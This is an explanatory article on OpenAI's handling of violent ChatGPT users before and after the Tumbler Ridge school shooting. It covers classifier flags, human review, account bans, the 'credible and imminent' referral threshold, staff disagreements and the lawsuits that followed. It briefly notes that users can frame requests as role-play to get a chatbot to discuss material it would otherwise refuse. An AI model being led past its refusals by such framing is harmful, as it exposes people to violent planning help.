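# OpenAI's debate over reporting threatening ChatGPT users to police, before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

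## The shooting and the path from a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, scans users' conversations for signs of danger and can tell the police when its staff believe a user is about to hurt someone. In 2025, staff argued about how sure they should be before doing so. The argument became public in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent content without telling police.

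### The shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old resident, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two people at a home in Tumbler Ridge and six at the town's secondary school, then died by suicide. The victims at the home were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old half-brother. Those at the school were a 39-year-old educator and five students aged 12 and 13. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices Tumbler Ridge, gave this corrected count the next day in *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026).

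News reports give eight, nine or ten dead, and all three numbers go back to the police. The RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026), issued on the evening of the shooting, listed six victims dead inside the school, two at the home and one who had died on the way to hospital, which made ten dead with the shooter. But that last victim had survived, and the corrected total was nine dead, made up of eight victims and the shooter. "Eight killed" and "nine dead" are therefore both right, while any report of nine victims or ten deaths predates the correction or repeats the mistake. Some stories also wrongly place all eight killings at the school.

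The number of injured is usually given as 27, as in the headline of Q107's *Tumbler Ridge B.C. school shooting*. That matches the two people airlifted to hospital with serious injuries plus about 25 others who went to the local clinic. The RCMP first said those 25 had non-life-threatening injuries, but a day later it reported that the clinic's assessments had found "no discernible physical injuries" among them. The figure is therefore better read as the number of people who needed medical attention.

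### From flag to referral

Most public information about OpenAI's handling of dangerous accounts in 2025 comes from OpenAI. The clearest description from that year is in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August, about two months after the company closed the shooter's account. At least the outline of that process existed in June, the month of the ban, though the details may have changed over the summer. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), an OpenAI post of 18 June about people who might try to make biological weapons, sketched the same sequence of automated monitoring, human review where needed, account suspension and, "in egregious cases", a notice to police.

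The path to a police report starts with a flag, an automated system's mark that a conversation or account may break OpenAI's rules. On an undated help page, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI explains that its tools check what users type, what ChatGPT answers and what files users upload. One of these tools is a classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories of harm. OpenAI's transparency report for European regulators covering 2024 lists harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and violence among the categories. Detection usually leads only to a warning or to ChatGPT not answering.

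A classifier analyzes only words and pictures, so it can flag people who pose no threat. A novelist writing a school shooting scene, a student asking about a famous shooting and someone rehearsing their own may all use similar words. A classifier can also miss a real threat if a user spreads a plan over many messages that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI acknowledged both problems in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes a later, revised version of the process. It wrote that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and that some risks only become clear across a long conversation or several conversations.

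OpenAI staff then review the flagged account and decide what to do about it. According to the August 2025 description, conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others go to "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies reads them and has the authority to act. OpenAI treated this review as an exception to the privacy it wanted for its users. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection the law gives to talks with a doctor or lawyer, but listed threats to someone's life and plans to harm others among the risks that might still go to a human reviewer.

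A reviewer is better than a classifier at judging from context whether a remark belongs to a story, a joke or a plan. But the reviewer still has only the chat log, which doesn't show whether the user can get a gun, whether officers have already been to the house, or what a parent or teacher has noticed, unless the user typed it there. Police can look into these things, but OpenAI mostly cannot. Much of the later argument about reporting concerns this gap, since a case that looks ambiguous from the conversation alone might look quite different to someone who also has the person's history.

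If the reviewers find a serious violation, they can ban the user by closing their account. OpenAI told the European regulators that manual review had typically found the violations that led to account closures, and that users could generally appeal to a human. A ban alone doesn't alert anyone outside the company. It also stops OpenAI from seeing what the person writes, unless they come back under another account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), an article for NPR.

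The last possible step is a referral, OpenAI's own decision to report a user to police. A case must first meet the referral threshold, the standard for making such a report. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, a spokesperson gave a slightly fuller wording, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

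On an ordinary reading, "credible" excludes fantasy and bluster, and "imminent" excludes harm that might come at some unknown later time. "To others" excludes suicide, and OpenAI confirmed in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In September, Altman announced an exception for users under 18. If a teenager was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. OpenAI did not define "credible" or "imminent" in either statement, which left a good deal to the judgment of whoever was reading the chats. "Imminent" is probably the harder of the two to satisfy, because a user can write alarming messages about killing people without ever saying when.

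OpenAI therefore had a lower threshold for banning users than for referring them to police, so it would ban some users without reporting them. By OpenAI's account, the shooter was one of them.

### Who does what inside OpenAI

Several groups within the company had, or allegedly had, a part in these decisions. The Intelligence and Investigations team (the investigations team) examines dangerous uses of OpenAI's products. In early 2025, it focused more on problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material than on violent users, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The legal department works with the investigators on referrals. Both teams report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who told Bond that they "define standards and processes for when to report cases to law enforcement" and apply them to individual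 cases.

Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads the global affairs team, which handles public policy, political relationships and public relations. People who were at the school during the shooting allege in lawsuits that this team overruled the investigators in the shooter's case. Kwon calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision.

The operations and product policy teams also matter to the internal debate. At technology companies generally, an operations team handles accounts and complaints day to day, while a product policy team writes the rules about what customers may do with a product. The people who write a rule can easily come to see its drawbacks differently from those who apply it to individual cases.

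OpenAI did not indicate in its public descriptions from 2025 which group made the final decision on police referrals. In August the company wrote, "We may refer it to law enforcement", and the lawsuits are in large part a dispute over who made that decision.

### Police requests, and the difference between "may" and "must"

In a referral, OpenAI contacts police who may never have heard of the user. People often confuse this with OpenAI's far more routine practice of answering police requests for data, in which police already have a suspect or an account in mind.

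OpenAI (2024) set out its procedure for police requests for user data in a July 2024 policy. American police need a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent for basic details such as a name or email address, and a warrant or equivalent for the conversations themselves. Police elsewhere, including the RCMP, can sometimes use their own country's legal process, but otherwise have to go through treaties between governments, which is slower. In an emergency, OpenAI may hand over data without court papers if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. An officer has to explain what the emergency is and why there is no time for the normal process. OpenAI (2025) kept these terms in the version that took effect on 1 January 2026, so they applied on the day of the shooting.

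OpenAI publishes how many government requests for user data it receives. For July to December 2025, it reported 224 requests for account details, of which 146 led to disclosure, 75 for the content of conversations, of which 62 did, and 10 emergency requests, of which 1 did. For the next six months, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620, 146 and 28 requests, respectively. These figures exclude referrals, which OpenAI makes on its own initiative, so they don't measure how often it reported violent users, and their growth is not evidence that it became more willing to do so.

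OpenAI is allowed to report some content and required to report other content, most clearly child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies that find this material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes reports on to police. The company doesn't have to decide whether the user is credible or the harm imminent. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026.

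For threats of violence, OpenAI has said that it *may* refer a case to police, under a threshold that it wrote and can change. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A law requiring such reports would take the decision away from the company, as the rule on child abuse material does. A federal court in California is considering, among other issues, whether OpenAI already had a duty to warn, a legal obligation to alert police or likely victims to a danger that someone else poses.

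### Dates

- **June 2025.** OpenAI's automated systems flagged the future shooter's account. Staff reviewed it, and the company banned the user without a referral.
- **Summer 2025.** OpenAI staff met to discuss about ten cases of users who had written about violence.
- **26 August 2025.** OpenAI published its description of human review and possible referral.
- **10 February 2026.** The shooting in Tumbler Ridge.
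- **Later in February 2026.** The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert Canadian police about the account.
- **February and March 2026.** Canadian officials pressed OpenAI for changes, and the company revised its reporting rules for the first time.
- **April 2026.** Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI published a longer account of its safeguards on 28 April. The next day seven families sued the company in California, as Field reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (2026).
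- **May 2026.** The summer 2025 meeting became public. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Georgia Wells, in *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*, cited unnamed sources on the objections among staff.
- **2 September 2026.** People who were at the school filed thirty more complaints, with the new allegation that the global affairs team had overruled the investigators.
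- **18 September 2026.** News broke that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, in a report by Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.
- **21 September 2026.** British Columbia announced its own lawsuit. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.
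- **6 October 2026.** US prosecutors announced the arrest of a man in Washington state, whom they accuse of conspiring with the shooter.
- **3 December 2026.** Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with narrow redactions and set 8 December as the date, as Faisal reported in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026).

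## June 2025: the account OpenAI banned and did not report

The public first learned of the shooter's ChatGPT account on 20 February 2026, ten days after the attack, when The Wall Street Journal published Georgia Wells's article *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago*. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Wells reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts were a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

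### Which parts OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI confirmed the main facts to CBC News the same day. It said that automated tools and human investigations had detected the account, that it had banned the user, and that the activity had not met the "higher threshold required" for a referral (Kulkarni, 2026, *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*). An RCMP spokesperson said that OpenAI had contacted the force after the shooting but had at first flagged the account only internally. Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the account, banned the user and did not refer the case to police.

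OpenAI also confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), but that could mean a long debate among many people or a brief review by one. The public still depends on The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources for the size of the group and for the split between employees who wanted to call police and leaders who didn't. OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the sources' claims, according to *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* (Christian, 2026), but that is weaker than confirming them.

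Christian also wrote that the sources themselves had recommended a warning. Wells wrote only that the sources described employees who urged one, and the sources may or may not have been among them. If they took part in the argument, they would know it first-hand but also have a stake in how it looked afterwards. Wells did not say how many of the dozen favoured a referral, which teams they came from or which leaders made the decision. Plaintiffs now allege that executives overruled the safety staff, which OpenAI disputes.

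OpenAI's fullest account of the decision is a letter of 26 February 2026 from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the human review had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral. She said the company found that the user had broken the policies, but did not refer the account because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, "based on what we could see at that time". She did not explain how the reviewers had reached that judgment. She wrote the letter eight months after the decision and two days after a meeting at which ministers had pressed the company over the case.

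### What the user had written

For seven months after the shooting, the public knew little about the chats beyond the description "gun violence". In September 2026, Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones published what he described as parts of the shooter's conversations. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first account after the shooter asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set at a famous, real shopping mall, according to a summary of his article in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

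Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. That is better evidence than a source's summary from memory. But Follman chose the extracts, did not disclose his sources, and got no answers from OpenAI. Mother Jones (2026) disclosed in an earlier article on chatbots and mass shootings that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The court-ordered release of the conversations, due on 8 December 2026, should let others check Follman's account.

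Follman told Vennavally-Rao that the chats also included long violent fantasies, discussion of weapons and talk of becoming notorious. But he was describing both of the shooter's accounts together, and some of this material may date from after the ban. The mall scenarios are the main detail reporters have tied to the first account, so they matter most for judging what OpenAI's reviewers could see in June.

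### Was the threat credible?

The user kept returning to gun violence over several days, so the posts were less likely to be a passing joke or a burst of temper. Some of the employees who discussed the posts saw them as a possible sign of real violence. If Follman is right about the mall, the user had also named a real place where people could be shot.

OpenAI also had reason by then to know that a ChatGPT user might carry out an attack. In late April 2025 it had identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, and it gave the information to police, according to a company statement quoted in Mother Jones. A man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas that January had also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had commented publicly on the case. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the Tumbler Ridge shooter gravely injured, argues in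 a lawsuit that OpenAI therefore acted with "full knowledge that ChatGPT had already been used to plan violence" (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). These cases are a good reason to take violent chats seriously, but they are much less help in picking out the dangerous user from all the others who write about shootings.

Other evidence suggested that the user might not have been planning an attack. The word "scenarios" fits fiction and games at least as well as plans, and someone inventing a massacre might choose a mall just because it is famous. Neither Wells nor OpenAI mentioned any sign in the June chats that the user had a gun or had begun to prepare.

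The strongest evidence that the user might be dangerous was probably outside ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that police had gone to the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. According to CP24, the authorities had apprehended the user under the Mental Health Act more than once. Mother Jones reported that officers responded in 2023 after the user started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. An RCMP officer given the user's name could probably have found much of this quickly, but OpenAI's reviewers had no access to police or medical records.

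OpenAI's reviewers might have found other material on the open internet. The shooter had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting, had posted pictures taken at a gun range, and had claimed online to have made a bullet cartridge with a 3D printer. The reviewers could have found any of this in June only if it was already online and they could connect it to the ChatGPT account. OpenAI has not said whether anyone looked, and it declined to answer written questions from Mother Jones about how it handles such cases.

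Based on what is public so far, a reasonable reviewer could have called the threat credible. The plaintiffs allege that the investigations team concluded the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", as Bond reported. OpenAI has released nothing from the review that would confirm or refute this.

### Was it imminent?

The evidence that an attack was "imminent" is much weaker. No published description of the June chats includes the user giving a date. The attack came eight months later, at a school instead of a mall. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, OpenAI was right that no attack was imminent.

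The decision not to report the account depended heavily on the word "imminent". OpenAI was right about the timing, since the shooting came eight months later, but that doesn't make the decision a good one, because the delay did nothing to protect the people in Tumbler Ridge.

The plaintiffs' descriptions of the review differ on whether the threat was imminent. In a claim filed in British Columbia in March 2026, Gebala's mother alleged that moderators had identified an *imminent* risk of serious harm, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The phrase Bond quoted from the later American lawsuits includes "credible" but not "imminent". If the American version is accurate, the investigators may have believed the threat and recommended a referral even though the case did not meet the written test's requirement of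 imminence. OpenAI's statement that the case fell short and the plaintiffs' claim that its own experts wanted to call the police could then both be true. The investigators' notes from June would probably settle this.

OpenAI has also described the test in slightly different ways. Its spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent *risk*, while O'Leary wrote six days later that the company had found no credible and imminent *planning*. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* used both words, "risk or planning", in reporting the company's first statement. Planning is harder to show than risk, because someone who owns a gun, hates their classmates and writes about massacres every night is a risk even if they have never typed out a plan.

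O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the newer criteria, the company would have referred the June account. This suggests that the reviewers had looked for those details in the chats and had not found enough of them. They may have had a target (the mall) and a general idea of the means (the guns), but apparently no timing.

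### Why an alarming case could still fail

To justify a ban, reviewers only had to show that the user had broken the rules, and the few days of messages in the chat log were enough to prove that. The decision to refer the user to police depended on what the user would do next, and the log contained only hints about that.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reviewer thought there was a 5% chance that this user would ever shoot someone, and a 1% chance of it happening within a month. Both figures are far higher than for an ordinary user, and would alarm anyone who believed them. But few people would call a 1% chance "imminent". The employees who wanted to call the police and the leaders who refused could have agreed on figures like these and disagreed only about how high the chance must be before officers go to someone's home.

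According to Q107, OpenAI justified its high bar for reporting by saying that it weighed the risk of violence against users' privacy, and that too much enforcement could distress a young person and their family, for example if police turned up unannounced. The user was 17 at the time, according to the March claim that Tech Newsday described. The concern is real, but it applied less to this household than to most because police had already been there several times, though OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know that.

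Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a worrying person is likely to become violent, tend to treat uncertainty about a threat's credibility as a reason to find out more. Mother Jones described how their teams combine mental health and police expertise and gather information beyond the first warning sign before deciding how to intervene. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, had to find the threat credible before they could pass it to the people best placed to check. One threat-assessment leader in American law enforcement told the magazine that organisations with a documented worry often "talk themselves out of it" for fear of making a wrongful report. The leader was describing a general pattern and had no stated knowledge of OpenAI's discussion, but the comment fits the events that Wells's sources described.

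### What the ban did, and the second account

The ban showed the user that OpenAI had noticed. The company had few options between banning the account and calling the police. It did not introduce parental controls until the autumn of 2025. These controls, which OpenAI described in April 2026, sometimes let it notify parents of a teenager's acute distress, but they work only if the family has linked its accounts.

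The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. According to O’Leary, OpenAI had a system for catching people who open a new account after a ban for violence, but it found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. The company then gave that account to the police. Families who sued in April 2026 say the company is lying about this system. Their complaint, quoted in techyes' *Tumbler ridge chagpt openai lawsuit* (2026), alleges that there were "no safeguards to evade" and that the shooter followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account after a ban. The known facts are consistent with either a weak system or none, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it tried to match new accounts to banned users.

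If Follman's reporting is accurate, the user gave an obvious clue on the second account by telling ChatGPT about the first ban, then continued to have violent conversations. Vennavally-Rao reported that the user was still using the chatbot on the day of the attack. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no answer. If they had, reviewers saw the warning signs a second time and did not act on them. If they hadn't, the automated detection failed, and lowering the referral threshold alone would not have fixed that, because reviewers can't refer a user they never see.

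The return fits what a threat-assessment source with decades of experience told Mother Jones, that people planning violence often get around a ban and carry on. A Canadian law enforcement source told the magazine that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with the user. That is an outsider's guess, and the ban alone is poor evidence for it because OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules anyway.

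However, the ban made the "imminent" part of the threshold harder to defend. Waiting to report a vague threat until it becomes more definite can be sensible, as long as somebody keeps watching. By closing the account, OpenAI gave up its own ability to monitor the user after judging the danger too uncertain to report. Any later sign that an attack was getting closer would have to come from somewhere else, and the RCMP did not know about the chats.

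## Summer 2025: the meeting on ten cases and the two sides inside OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, staff from four parts of OpenAI met to discuss roughly ten users who had written about violence, and to work out when the company should report such people to the police. The meeting took place months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting but became public almost three months after it, through an article by Wells in The Wall Street Journal.

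AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) dates the article to 2 May 2026. By then, Altman had written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026), and seven families had just sued. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts* listed the disagreement among staff alongside the families' lawsuits, a criminal investigation in Florida, and a double-murder suspect in Tampa who, prosecutors say, had asked ChatGPT whether to hide a body in a dumpster. A reader could easily mistake the staff disagreement for an argument about how to respond to the shooting.

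The meeting is also easy to confuse with the June discussion of the shooter's account, because Wells broke both stories using unnamed sources and the numbers are similar. In June, about a dozen employees discussed one user, while employees at the summer meeting discussed about ten users.

### Who met, and why they looked at real cases

The investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams attended, according to Wells's sources. The teams had gathered the cases to help set criteria for referrals.

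OpenAI already had a threshold, but it had not publicly defined "credible" or "imminent". People who agree on a rule in those words can still disagree about almost every user it might cover, and discussing real cases exposes those disagreements. If one team would refer a user and another would not, they have to say which fact they weigh differently, and that fact can become part of the criteria. Courts clarify vague legal standards in much the same way, by deciding individual disputes.

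Ten cases can't show which team is right, though, because OpenAI would have to know what the users went on to do, and a company usually can't find that out after banning someone. The cases were probably not typical either. A meeting like this tends to cover hard cases, where people disagree about whether to report the user. The teams may have disagreed about many of these ten but agreed about most of the violent users they came across.

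Looking at cases together can also change how serious they seem. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each of the ten users had a 2% chance of attacking someone. A police visit to any one of them would very probably be a mistake. But if the cases were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten would attack someone would be about 18%. Reporting all ten would mean making nine or ten false reports for that chance of reaching an attacker. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about calling the police, depending on whether they thought mainly about the group or about each user separately.

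The known list of attendees does not include the global affairs team. Bond reported that the plaintiffs allege global affairs, rather than the lawyers, overruled the investigators on the shooter's account. The two accounts could both be true, since the June decision was about a single user and the meeting was about criteria. The meeting shows that lawyers and investigators disagreed about referrals in general, but it is weak evidence about who decided the June case.

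If Kwon, the chief strategy officer, already oversaw both the investigators and the lawyers in 2025, he would have been the natural person to settle a disagreement between them. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked him to.

### What the investigators wanted

The investigations team wanted OpenAI to refer more users. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of Wells's article, puts the number of referrals at 15 to 30 in a typical year. The meeting covered about ten cases, a third to two-thirds of that number, so the choice of criteria could have changed the yearly total a great deal.

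The figure comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI's published counts of government requests can't confirm it because they cover cases where police approached the company. "Typical year" also suggests a longer record than OpenAI had. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by the summer of 2025 it had existed for only two full calendar years. Its audience was growing fast, so if referrals stayed between 15 and 30 a year, the share of users OpenAI reported must have been falling.

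It is also unclear which referrals the figure includes. It must exclude legally required reports of child sexual abuse material, because OpenAI makes tens of thousands of those. It might include referrals over fraud or other crimes, in which case the number of violent users reported was even lower.

For a product of ChatGPT's size, 15 to 30 referrals is very few. In a September 2025 interview, Altman raised the fear that as many as 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. Suicide is a different danger, and OpenAI was deliberately not referring those cases to police at the time, but the estimate gives some idea of how many people in serious trouble were using ChatGPT. Still, the low number of referrals doesn't prove that OpenAI was missing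 attackers, because people who tell a chatbot about a murder they are about to commit may be very rare.

OpenAI later reported far more referrals. On 30 October 2026 it wrote that it had made over 200 in the third quarter of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At the old rate, a quarter would have produced between four and eight. That is at least a 25-fold increase if both figures count the same thing, but they may not, because OpenAI gave no breakdown and its rules had changed by then. Still, the size of the increase makes it hard to argue that a company like OpenAI could manage only 15 to 30 referrals a year. OpenAI eventually moved a long way toward what the investigators had wanted.

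How far they wanted to go in 2025 is harder to say. "More than 30" could mean 40 or several thousand. With 40, OpenAI would be reporting a few more of the most worrying users each year, while with several thousand it would regularly be giving police the names of people who, in most cases, would probably never hurt anyone.

The investigators may have thought that some of the ten users already posed a credible and imminent risk and that OpenAI was failing to follow its own rule, or they may have accepted that the users fell short of that threshold and wanted a new rule. The summary line of Wells's article refers to failures to alert police when users "describe plans for real-world violence". A person can have a plan without a date, so the phrase fits an objection to the word "imminent" somewhat better. But it is a journalist's phrase, and the investigators may have put their objection differently.

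The investigators had good reason to be worried, since their job was to examine dangerous uses of OpenAI's products. A colleague who reads a two-line summary of a user's messages may miss how long they continued or how their tone changed over a week. But people whose job is to look for danger may come to overestimate it. They also have more reason to fear a missed threat than a false report, because the missed threat is the one people will ask them about afterwards.

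### What the lawyers feared

The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. It also warned that too much enforcement would itself do harm, including the distress a police visit can cause a young person and their family.

A referral to the police invades a user's privacy in a way that a ban does not, because officers learn the person's name and some of what they wrote, which the person may have thought was private. Unlike a ban, which OpenAI can reverse by reopening the account, a referral can't be undone once the police have read it.

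When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police, Futurism collected angry reactions. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer and blogger, compared the practice to the government surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, asked what it would mean for the AI tools that some lawyers use to sort through evidence. That is a fair question, because the files in a murder case can be full of threats and descriptions of killing, and the person uploading them is just doing their job.

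These critics did not know how rarely OpenAI made referrals, because the company had not published a number. Some might have minded less if they had known it was a few dozen a year at most, but others objected to the practice itself. The reaction suggests that the lawyers were defending something users wanted, although angry posts online don't reliably show what most users think.

heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lived or where the company had its headquarters, and pointed out that it could contact the user's local police only if it knew the user's location. This complicates the investigators' request, because a report to the wrong police force invades the user's privacy without protecting anyone.

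The lawyers' concern about young people was plausible. The Western Journal's *Florida Boy, 13, Arrested from School* reports that in September 2025, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a 13-year-old who had used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class, and that he told them he was "just trolling". The alert came from Gaggle, a program that monitors students' use of school devices, and OpenAI had no part in it. But the boy was arrested over one typed sentence, which is the kind of outcome the legal team was worried about.

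The Florida case also shows how hard it is to write good criteria. The boy's question included a victim and a setting. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in June 2025, as described so far, had no date and concerned a mall that the shooter never attacked. If the boy was telling the truth when he said he was joking, criteria that rely on specific details would have wrongly ranked him as a greater threat than the shooter.

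An investigator could reasonably reply that the Florida alert worked, because an officer spoke to the boy and could judge him in person. On this view, the arrest caused the harm, and better police work would have avoided it. But OpenAI does not control what officers do with a report. If some police forces arrest a teenager over a bad joke, the company has to count that among the likely results of a referral.

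The arguments that Wells's sources attributed to the legal team all concern harm to users. The lawyers probably also considered OpenAI's own legal exposure, as company lawyers normally do. It is unclear which option that would have led them to favor, since a person OpenAI wrongly reported might sue, and so might the victims of someone it failed to report.

The lawyers' view seems to have been close to company policy, since OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons in February 2026 for not having reported the shooter. The lawyers were probably defending the existing practice at the meeting, while the investigators were trying to change it.

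### Was Altman at the meeting?

There is no good evidence that Altman was involved. Inshorts attributes the privacy argument to the legal team and does not mention him, and the four groups known to have attended were all departments below him. He was, however, making a similar argument in public at about the same time.

In July 2025, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that people should have "the same concept of privacy" for conversations with AI as they have with a therapist (Smith, 2025). He was complaining that a court could force OpenAI to hand over someone's most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit, whereas the meeting was about reports that OpenAI would make by its own choice. His remark sounds like the legal team's position, but someone could dislike forced disclosure and still want the company to call the police about a user who seemed dangerous. Therapists similarly keep patients'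 secrets but can often break confidentiality when a patient threatens to hurt someone.

By September, Altman was openly making exceptions. In an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News covered, he called it "very reasonable" to contact the authorities about some suicidal teenagers, provided that OpenAI had tried to reach their parents first. This is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that police visits do young people too much harm.

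Altman therefore shared the lawyers' general concern for privacy, but his public remarks don't show what he would have done with the ten cases, and he may not have known about them. The remarks are not evidence that he argued against the investigators at the meeting or that he agreed with the legal team's position on the cases.

### The Tennessee student and the Texas teenager

Wells contrasted two cases. OpenAI referred a student in Tennessee to the police, but not a teenager in Texas who had used ChatGPT to role-play school shootings. In a role-play, the user and the chatbot make up a story together, each playing some of the characters.

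The obvious justification for the difference is that the Texas teenager was writing fiction. A made-up shooting does not meet a rule that requires a credible threat, because the user has not claimed to intend any violence. Teenagers write and play violent stories all the time. If OpenAI reported everyone who did so with ChatGPT, it would send police to many homes for no reason, which is the over-enforcement the legal team warned about.

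But someone considering a real attack can also use fiction to rehearse it or to get the chatbot to discuss things it would otherwise refuse to. Most people who role-play a school shooting will never commit one, but the few who might are hard to find if reviewers stop reading closely once they see a story. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's June chats described "scenarios", so that account may have resembled the Texas case more than the Tennessee one. If OpenAI's reviewers habitually treated invented violence as harmless, they would misjudge users like this one.

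A better question is how much of the user's real life is in the story. A role-play set in an invented school with invented pupils is weak evidence of anything. It would be much more worrying if it used the teenager's own school and real classmates' names, or if the teenager kept stepping out of the story to ask how to get a particular gun. Repetition matters too, because one evening of violent fiction could be boredom, but weeks of the same scene start to look like a fixation. None of this would prove that the teenager was planning an attack, but it would give a reviewer a better reason for a decision than the fact that the chat was a story.

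Reviewers also have to consider who wrote what, because ChatGPT writes much of the text in a role-play. A log with a long, detailed description of a shooting may contain only a few short prompts from the user, while in another log with the same number of violent words, the user may have pushed the story towards violence at every turn.

Other explanations for the difference have less to do with how dangerous the two users were. OpenAI may have been able to identify and locate the Tennessee student more easily, which is a reasonable factor because police can't visit a person they can't find. If the "student" was an adult at a university, the lawyers' concern about young people would have applied more strongly in Texas. The cases may also have gone to different reviewers. That would not be a good reason for a different result, and written criteria are partly meant to prevent it.

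The outcomes don't prove that either decision was correct. OpenAI's referral of the Tennessee student shows that its staff were worried, not that the student was dangerous. The Texas teenager may have been harmless, or may have been someone a parent or counsellor urgently needed to talk to.

A counsellor might well have been the best option in Texas. The case is weak both for calling the police about a role-play and for doing nothing about a teenager who keeps acting out school shootings. The investigators and the lawyers argued mostly about whether to call the police, which left little room to consider involving a concerned adult who wasn't a police officer.

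OpenAI later tried to rely less on this kind of judgment by limiting what ChatGPT will write. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced in the October 2026 post that it would restrict reconstructions of past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. With these restrictions, OpenAI doesn't need to guess why someone wants the material, but it still has to decide whether to report a person who has already spent a week asking for it.

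### What is still unknown about the meeting

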